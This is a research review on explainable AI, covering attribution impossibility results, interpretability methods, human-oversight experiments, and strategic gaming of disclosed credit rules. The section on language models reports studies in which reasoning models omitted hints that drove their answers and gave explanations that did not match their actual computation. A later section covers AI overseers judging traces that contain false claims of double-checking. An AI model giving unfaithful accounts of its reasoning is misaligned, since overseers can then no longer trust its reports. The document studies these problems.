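Better software can't remove all of these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose feature credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. The theorem concerns a user who wants to know what would happen if one feature changed.

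A feature's SHAP value doesn't show whether a small change in that feature would raise or lower the prediction, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose a model uses only debt payments as a share of income and puts an applicant's risk at 23%, while the average risk in the background files is 15%. SHAP then attributes the difference of 8 percentage points to debt, whether the predicted risk rises steadily with debt or peaks just below the applicant's level and then falls. Paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk in the first case but raise it in the second.

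The general proof uses the same idea:

1. Fix any behaviour of the model close to the applicant.
2. Adjust the model's output far from the applicant, where some of the background files lie, until the feature's credit reaches any chosen value.
3. Do the same for a second model that behaves in the opposite way close to the applicant, and choose the same credit.
4. A user who sees only the credit can't tell the two models apart.

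A user might have a rule for judging a feature's effect from its credit. If the rule gives a correct "yes" at least 70% of the time for every model where raising the feature would raise the output, then it also gives a wrong "yes" at least 70% of the time for some other model. In the worst case, the rule is therefore no better than guessing. The theorem requires a flexible model, such as a neural network of reasonable size, and doesn't apply to linear models.

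Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing when used to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but all the methods were close to random guessing on images. The researchers advise defining the question first and then running the model on many altered cases.

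Madsen and colleagues note that methods such as SHAP, which run altered cases through a model, often use inputs unlike any in its training data. A file that combines one customer's age with another's employment history might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for such a file is little evidence of how it treats real people.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different result and checked the proof by computer. They showed that a ranking of features can't always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together, and retraining produces two equally accurate models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on rent. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and rent first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking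 can't leave the two features tied.

The proof's practical importance depends on how often such pairs of models occur. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which cut reversals to below 1%. But the averaged ranking describes all the models together, so if the bank uses just one of them, the ranking may be false for the model that refused the applicant.

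An additive model's printed curves are exactly the ones the bank uses, although they can change when the bank retrains the model. Post-hoc methods can produce several defensible explanations for the same prediction by the same model, and a party with an interest in the outcome can pick a favourable one.

### Explanations of trained language models

Scoring how much each word in a prompt contributed to the output reveals little about how a language model composed a long answer, so researchers also study the model's hidden states. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept, such as the tense of a verb, from the hidden state. As Madsen and colleagues explain, a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

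A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list prepared in advance. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

(difference between the original and the rewritten hidden state)² + λ × total strength of the active directions

where a larger λ leaves fewer directions active. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and give it a name. In an Anthropic model, one direction corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

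In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested the autoencoders on artificial hidden states built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the hidden states. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

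They then used real hidden states from Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and applied the same logic as the tests with randomised image networks. They fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, or let its directions move only a little from a random start, and trained the rest. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on a test of how well a description predicts when a direction is active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained versions. The partly random versions scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's answers. High scores on the usual tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the units in which the model computes, although these results don't prove that the learned directions are meaningless.

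Circuit tracing follows how such features influence one another as a model produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced the strongest influences for a single prompt. They then checked the result by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another calculated the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

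The mismatch in the addition example matters because many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may take that text as an explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested whether the text reflects how models reach their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

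Both models date from early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. The written steps may be more informative when a model can't solve a problem without them. But a loan officer who asked such a model to assess an application couldn't assume that its stated reasons included the decisive one.

### Replace the model, or test it harder

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that no explanation of an opaque model can be perfectly faithful, because one that computed everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which. Even an explanation that matches every prediction may use different features from the model. For example, a model might predict rearrest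 from age and criminal record, while an explanation that refers to race matches most of its predictions because race is correlated with both. Rudin suggested calling such explanations summaries of predictions instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted Rudin's premise, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they aimed for accuracy near one case. Rudin's argument is strongest against a simple model offered as a substitute for the opaque one in every case. It is weaker against a narrow statement such as "without the missed payment, the bank would have lent", which can be exactly true of the 500-tree model without reproducing it. The applicant can learn from such a statement how to get the loan, but not whether the bank's rule is reasonable.

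Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models. Others have concluded from similar failures that explanations matter less than proof that a model works. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long used treatments whose mechanism nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades based on evidence that it worked, before anyone knew how. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that a heat map may show that a network used the right part of an X-ray without showing what it found there, so the doctor has to guess. They recommended thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, and warned against making explainability a requirement.

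Which conclusion is more convincing depends partly on the available alternatives to an opaque model. For loan applications, an additive model often loses little accuracy, so Rudin's advice is easy to follow. For X-rays, a hospital can use a concept bottleneck only if doctors can name the relevant signs, so it has to rely more on validation. But validation produces error rates for groups of people, which wouldn't show a refused applicant that the missed payment on her file belongs to someone else.

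Validation can also miss a fault that the test data share with the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-back messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed a similar problem in a network that read chest X-rays partly by the word "portable" printed on the image. Tests at a hospital with different equipment might have exposed it too, which supports the case for outside validation.

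The best defence of post-hoc explanations is that they help developers find faults in a model. An explanation doesn't need to be fully faithful for this purpose, because it only has to suggest where to look. The developer can then remove the suspicious feature and run the model again, and a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. An explanation that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, since a feature can receive no credit and still change the output. If a saliency map doesn't highlight the word "portable" on X-rays, the developer should still erase the word from some of them and see whether the diagnoses change.

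## Experiments on whether people oversee better when they can see how a model works

Unlike a developer looking for faults, a loan officer using a model sees one file at a time, has a few minutes for it and must accept or overrule the model's estimate. The main worry is overreliance, or following a model's advice when it is wrong. Advocates of interpretable models hope that officers who can see how the model works will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this hope by giving people the same advice with and without showing them how the model reached it.

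Their results depend heavily on what they measure.

| Measure | How a researcher could test a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask the officer to guess the model's estimate for a new file |
| Trust | Ask how competent the officer thinks the model is |
| Reliance | Compare the officer's final estimate with the model's |
| Decision accuracy | Count the officer's right decisions across all files |
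| Error detection | Count how many of the model's mistakes the officer corrects |

Someone who catches more of a model's mistakes can still make less accurate decisions overall. If the model is right on 90 files out of 100, an officer who always follows it catches no mistakes but is 90% accurate, while an officer who corrects five of the ten mistakes but also overturns ten correct estimates is 85% accurate.

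People can also misjudge how well they have checked something, so *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on people who oversee AI coding agents, measures oversight in three ways. Participants completed six programming tasks, four of which contained a planted defect. The researchers recorded how thoroughly participants thought they had checked, what they did to look for further evidence, and whether they found and fixed a defect with no obvious signs.

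### Apartment prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, whom they recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, which means that they filed their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 1,250 participants and worked as follows:

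1. The researchers fitted a linear model to apartment sales on the Upper West Side of New York. It used two features and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A larger version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.
2. They randomly gave each participant the small or the large model, with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.
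3. Participants practised on ten apartments and saw the true price after each one.
4. For each of twelve new apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, matched for eleven of the twelve test apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

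People who saw the weights of the small model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the large model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions. Those who saw the small model's weights also reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

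The last two apartments were included to test whether people would catch a bad prediction. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three. Neither model used the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the small model added $700,000 for the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this inflated price less than people who could not.

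The evidence on the two-bathroom apartment was less clear. People deviated from the model's price by similar amounts whether or not they saw its weights, but those who saw them made less accurate estimates. The group without a model made the most accurate estimates.

### Overload and anchoring

The later experiments tried to find out why visible weights had made the mistake harder to correct.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible weights on correcting the model's mistakes |
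|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Fewer corrections for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to resemble the rest of the country | Fewer corrections for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Collected participants' own estimates before introducing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warned half the participants about unusual apartments | Fewer corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

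Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who could calculate the model's price also had that price in mind when they made their own estimate, an effect called anchoring. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at each apartment and written down their own price. In the fourth, a line of red text pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, and people who saw the weights then did about as well as the others.

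The third experiment also used a more direct measure of reliance, the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, learns that the model predicts $1,000,000 and changes their estimate to $900,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. It also did not change when the researchers described the hidden model as a human expert.

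A bank could copy both remedies cheaply by having officers record a judgement before they see the score, and by flagging files unlike those in the training data. The experiments also give a reason to keep the weights readable for people other than the officers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at the weights, noticed how much the model added to its price estimate for a bathroom, and used this to design cases the model would get wrong. They say that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The bank's model reviewer could check the scorecard's weights for such faults without the pressure of deciding on an applicant.

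The participants were amateurs using one linear model for a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50. Valuers who know the neighbourhood might notice a third bathroom without being warned. The small model may also have looked crude to people who could see six facts that it ignored.

### Adding an explanation to AI advice

Most experiments test post-hoc explanations of an opaque model rather than interpretable models. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between options with one right answer. It measures effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the spread of individual scores.

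People who had AI advice with an explanation did better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this help would outperform about 70% of people without it. But most of the gain came from the advice. Adding an explanation to the same kind of advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough for the average person to outperform about 54% of people who had advice without an explanation.

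Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or the removal of many participants from the analysis.

| Risk of bias | Studies | Extra gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero. In the comparison with no help, however, the effect was larger in the low-risk studies. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and explanations that show similar past cases.

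The results behind this average differ between tasks, and a few unusual ones account for much of the variation. Haag excluded tasks in which people estimate a quantity, so the studies do not include the apartment experiments. Few of the 33 studies used models that were interpretable to begin with, so the average is weak evidence about whether loan officers would benefit from a scorecard.

### When the pair does worse than its better half

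People who get advice from an AI may make better decisions than they would alone, but worse ones than the AI would make alone. Suppose a loan officer working alone is right 70% of the time, a model alone 85%, and the two together 80%. The model's advice has improved the officer's decisions, but the bank would make fewer mistakes if it used the model alone.

According to a summary by MIT Sloan, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this stricter comparison to 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone, and explanations did not change this. Combinations tended to do better than either alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

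Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) replied in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected included conditions with such feedback.

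Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results according to whether participants had received feedback. The estimates compare the pair with its better member, so a negative number means the pair did worse.

| Condition | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. This fits the idea that people can use an explanation once they have seen which kinds of reasons go with wrong answers. But only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may therefore have differed from the others in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

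Learning from feedback is hard in lending, because a borrower may default two years after the officer approved the loan. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. The bank could instead train officers on old files with known outcomes, though these would include only the applicants it had accepted.

### Explanations that people do not read

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) was planned as a study of how the presentation of explanations affects trust. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. Most participants also saw an explanation, presented as a text, a bar chart or coloured cells in a table. The suggestions were right about 73% of the time.

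The researchers tested whether participants were paying attention by hiding in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Careless participants had not ruined the study, since people who decided quickly were at least as accurate as people who took their time. Across the 283 participants in the analysis, including a group that saw no explanations, accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one. The final figure is almost exactly the AI's own accuracy, and people could have reached it by following the AI's suggestions without reading the explanations.

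Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It was also in the easiest task, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read on. In general, they spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. An officer who makes the same mistake as the model is therefore unlikely to study the explanation that might reveal it.

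### Trust and responsibility

Explanations can also have unintended effects on people who do read them. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person judged twelve cars with advice from a random forest, and about half of the participants also saw SHAP explanations. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make half of its advice wrong.

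On average, participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 1.0 times and gave up a wrong answer for right advice 0.6 times. The advice therefore did more harm than good, as might be expected given that it was wrong half the time.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who had seen explanations considered it more transparent. People who considered it more transparent also trusted its competence more and assigned it more responsibility, and both attitudes went together with abandoning right answers more often. Matschak and colleagues estimated the strength of each link. The total effect of perceived transparency on abandoning right answers is the direct effect plus the routes through trust and responsibility:

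−0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327) = −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

Transparency on its own seems to have helped people resist bad advice, but the extra trust and the shift of responsibility outweighed this benefit. None of the links to people's ability to correct wrong answers was significant.

This is a plausible mechanism, but the experiment supports only part of it. The researchers randomized who saw explanations but not who trusted the AI, so participants who had followed its advice all along might have rated it as competent to justify having done so. The correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning right answers was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. The stakes were also low, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

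### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomised trial with written cases to test whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were as causes.

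Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in a university account of the trial, describe one such model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

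| Help from the model | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, and the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate with the biased model than without it.

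The maps did contain a clue, since according to Malcom and Smith they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use it, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A plain statement such as "this model adds 30 points for patients over 80" would have removed most of these steps, but the trial did not test one. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against heat maps than against interpretable models.

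Other medical studies also find that the advice matters more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and a saliency map, but the increase from adding the map was not significant. In another study from the review, with 118 participants who were not medical experts, counterfactual explanations led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME. Since Haag found that counterfactual explanations had almost no effect on accuracy, a hospital should not base its choice of explanation method on which one users like. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

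Some experiments make it almost impossible for explanations to help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports a study in which physicians received both safe and dangerous recommendations for the same patient scenario, with identical explanations, so the explanation could not help them tell which recommendation was safe. The dangerous recommendations were also deliberately extreme, and physicians might follow borderline ones more often.

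### AI systems as overseers

Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another's work, because people cannot keep up with the volume. The model being checked often supplies a trace, its own account of the steps it took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such traces make AI overseers too trusting.

Each of their 19 tasks was a request for a restaurant that met several conditions, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommended a restaurant that met either every condition or all but one. The overseer saw the recommendation and a set of customer reviews, including one that revealed any unmet condition, and had to accept or reject the recommendation.

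The researchers wrote the traces from templates and varied only their detail. The levels were no trace, a four-step summary, a walk through every condition, and a more elaborate trace that also said the assistant had double-checked the critical condition. That claim was false whenever the recommendation was bad. Five overseers made 4,551 usable judgements.

The overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail in the traces, nearly always for the right reason. But they also rejected more of the good ones as the traces grew longer. Whether the reviews were labelled with the restaurant's name also made a large difference. The table gives the share of good recommendations that three of the overseers rejected.

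| Overseer | No trace, unlabelled reviews | Most elaborate trace, unlabelled reviews | No trace, labelled reviews | Most elaborate trace, labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were much steadier. Their wrongful rejections rose by 8 and 11 points with unlabelled reviews, but the upward trend was not significant.

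Chen and colleagues distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, how well it can tell bad work from good, from its criterion, how much doubt it needs before it rejects something. Averaged over all five overseers, sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion moved towards rejection. If an organisation checked 500 good and 500 bad recommendations with unlabelled reviews, going from no trace to a detailed one would lead it to reject about 7 more bad recommendations and about 105 more good ones. The detailed trace would therefore be worth having only if accepting a bad recommendation did at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

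When the reviews had no labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting good work were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that complaint. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, overseers treated a condition as failed because no review confirmed it. A human supervisor could not have used the overseers' confidence to filter out the worst mistakes, since Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected good work and 94.9 when it accepted it.

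These AI overseers rejected too much advice, unlike the people who saw the apartment model's weights, who accepted too much. In both experiments, extra detail changed the decisions without making the overseer better at telling good advice from bad. But the restaurant tasks always displayed the decisive evidence, so they didn't test whether an elaborate trace would hide a subtler error. Chen and colleagues also did not give the tasks to people, who might react differently to the same traces.

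### Decisions without consequences

Few participants in these experiments faced serious consequences for mistakes. The people who estimated apartment prices received the same fee however badly they did, and the clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions rather than in practice. No participant had to explain a decision to a refused applicant, a supervisor or a court, so the experiments lacked what Bovens calls a forum. They therefore test whether transparency improves judgement, but not whether it makes anyone more accountable.

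The results could change in either direction if participants had to justify their decisions to a forum. Matschak and colleagues cite research by Lerner and Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgements processed information more carefully. A loan officer who has to defend each refusal might read an explanation that an anonymous online worker would skip. But if the bank asks officers to justify only decisions that overrule the model, following the model becomes the safe choice even when the explanation looks wrong.

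Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they both recognise a problem and have enough control to do something about it. Otherwise an organisation may create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Participants in the experiments could always overrule the model, but a loan officer who has fifty files a day, or whose manager discourages overrides, may not be able to.

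Gaube and colleagues also distinguish checking single outputs from monitoring a system over time. Nearly all the experiments concern single outputs, so they do not test whether a reviewer looking at a month's refusals would notice a pattern.

A bank could test some of this on its own staff. It could plant old files with known errors among the day's applications, randomly show officers either the full scorecard or only the total, and tell half of them that a supervisor will review their decisions. The bank could then measure directly how often officers catch the planted errors, and comparing the groups would show whether officers use the scorecard better when they know they will have to answer for the result.

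## A field experiment on what disclosure costs in performance

Loan applicants, like loan officers, can react to seeing how a model works. A bank may lose some accuracy by choosing a simpler model and more by publishing it, because applicants who know the rule can change their behaviour to suit it. If a lender announces that people who send few texts are more likely to repay, applicants can text less without becoming any better at repaying, and the number of texts stops predicting repayment. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

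Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the performance lost to disclosure in a field experiment in Kenya, where many lenders use phone apps to decide on small loans. The apps record how applicants use their phones and compute a credit score from that data. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan.

### Paying people to act like high earners

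Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to traits such as income, which they predicted from phone use. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi, asked them about their income and other traits, and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their calls, texts and app use, but not the content of any message. The experiment then went as follows:

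1. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. Some participants faced a deduction instead.
3. The researchers fitted a standard rule to the control data. They also fitted a robust rule, which allowed for the changes in behaviour that the rule itself would cause. Each used at most three features, so that participants could understand it.
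4. In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. Chance determined which rule set the payment and whether participants could see it. Those who could also got a calculator with sliders that showed how each change would affect their pay.

The second step measured how hard each behaviour was to change. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ units takes effort worth ½cΔ². Someone who earns r cents per unit does best to stop at Δ = r/c, so the researchers could estimate c from the size of the response. A reward of one cent per text led to about 25 extra texts a week. The same reward for each person called during working hours increased the number of people called by only half a person. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, because they depend on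 other people.

### Why a strong feature can deserve a small weight

The robust rule minimises the error that remains after people have responded to it. Suppose a programme's records show that the right weekly payment for each person is

$20 + $3 × texts + $2 × calls received

where people naturally score +1 or −1 on each feature. Texts are the stronger predictor. Nobody finds it worthwhile to change the number of calls they receive. Half the people have no time to send extra texts either, but the other half can raise their text score by n units with effort worth n²/4 dollars.

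If the programme pays w dollars per unit of texts, the second half gain most at n = 2w, which raises their pay by 2w². The programme can lower everyone's base payment by the average rise, w². That still leaves half the people overpaid by w² and the others underpaid by w². Giving texts a weight of w instead of 3 also puts every payment wrong by 3 − w dollars in one direction or the other. If spare time is unrelated to natural texting habits, the average squared error is

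(3 − w)² + w⁴

which is lowest at w = 1. The table gives the root mean square error.

| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls received | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3 | $2 | $12.73 |
| Standard rule with a lower base payment | $3 | $2 | $9.00 |
| Rule without texts | $0 | $2 | $3.00 |
| Robust rule | $1 | $2 | $2.24 |

The better predictor gets half the weight of the weaker one, but giving it no weight would be worse. The harm comes from differences in how easily people can send extra texts. If everyone could send them equally easily, lowering the base payment would remove the whole error, although people would still waste effort.

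The real rules for income differed in a similar way. The standard rule paid 0.6 cents for each call made and deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid nearly as much per call but cut the deduction for texts to 0.1 cents. It also used evening texts, which were harder to change, instead of texts received.

### What disclosure cost

Participants who knew only the goal were bad at guessing the rule. When the app paid them to act like high earners, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, though the changes could have been due to chance. Participants who saw the rule mostly changed their behavior in the rewarded direction.

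The researchers measured the performance loss from disclosure by comparing how well the robust rule did when participants could see it with how well the standard rule did when they could not. In 2020 they estimated this loss at no more than 13% for income and 8% across three outcomes (income, intelligence and phone activity). They revised the analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), which covers more outcomes and about five times as many weekly observations.

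| Root mean square error of payments | Standard rule, secret | Standard rule, disclosed | Robust rule, disclosed | Cost of disclosure with the robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2020 draft | $3.24 | $3.87 | $3.66 | 13% |
| Three outcomes, 2020 draft | $4.00 | $4.93 | $4.31 | 8% |
| Income, 2025 draft | $3.55 | $3.68 | $3.48 | None |
| All outcomes, 2025 draft | $3.78 | $4.64 | $4.13 | 9% |

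Disclosing the standard rule raised the overall error by 23% in both drafts, and anticipating manipulation removed more than half of that increase. An intermediate version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), gave increases of 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the robust one. The income figures are much less certain than the overall ones because each comes from fewer than 100 weekly observations.

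Björkegren and colleagues call their estimates of the performance loss from disclosure upper bounds because they test the secret rule before anyone has worked it out, when it performs best. Real lenders cannot count on their rules staying secret. The 2025 draft cites a fraudster who spent months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. If people sometimes crack the secret rule, its error rises and the loss from disclosure shrinks. The 2025 estimate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a loss of anywhere from about 1% to 18%, and the "upper bound" is not a statistical limit.

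Other features of the experiment make it hard to apply the figures to a bank. The income rule explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so even when the rule was secret, its error was only about 1% lower than if everyone had received the same payment. If disclosure raised the error by 13%, the programme would probably have done better by paying everyone the same amount. A lender with a stronger model has more accuracy to lose. Applicants for a large loan would also have more reason to adapt than people who could earn at most $10 a week.

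The choice of outcomes may have exaggerated the performance lost through disclosure. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they favoured outcomes for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably. These tend to be outcomes whose rules are easy to manipulate.

A firm could estimate the performance loss from disclosure before publishing anything, by measuring how people respond to rewards for single behaviours. In the 2020 draft, however, this method predicted a loss of 8% for income and 4% overall, well below the 13% and 8% that the researchers then observed.

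Many firms instead keep the rule secret and retrain it when people adapt. In a simulation designed to show how badly this can fail, Björkegren and colleagues found that the retrained rule kept switching between large and small weights on the easiest feature to change. Its average squared error swung between about 4,200 and 1,500, compared with 7 for the robust rule.

### When adapting is real improvement

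In the Kenyan experiment, making extra phone calls did not raise anyone's income, so every change that participants made was gaming. Other features can cause the outcome they predict. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, show mathematically that a firm that uses such features can gain from publishing its rule.

In their model, a firm pays a fixed wage and wants to hire talented people but cannot observe talent, so it uses two features. The causal feature, such as training, makes people more productive and costs talented people less to acquire. The correlational feature is more common among talented people but has no effect on their work, and anyone can fake it at almost no cost.

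1. While the rule is secret, applicants don't know what the correlational feature is. It helps the firm to recognise talented applicants, who therefore have little reason to train.
2. When the firm publishes the rule, less talented applicants fake the correlational feature and it becomes useless.
3. Talented applicants now have to train more to stand out.
4. If training is much cheaper for them, only they train, and the firm can tell the two groups apart. If it is only slightly cheaper, both groups train and the firm hires both. The firm still gains if training raises productivity enough.

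The firm may have even more reason to publish when the correlational feature is a strong predictor, because talented applicants would otherwise rely on it instead of training. But applicants pay for the training, and they would be better off with secrecy in most of the cases where the firm prefers transparency. Wang and colleagues' result is thus the opposite of the usual view that openness helps applicants at the firm's expense.

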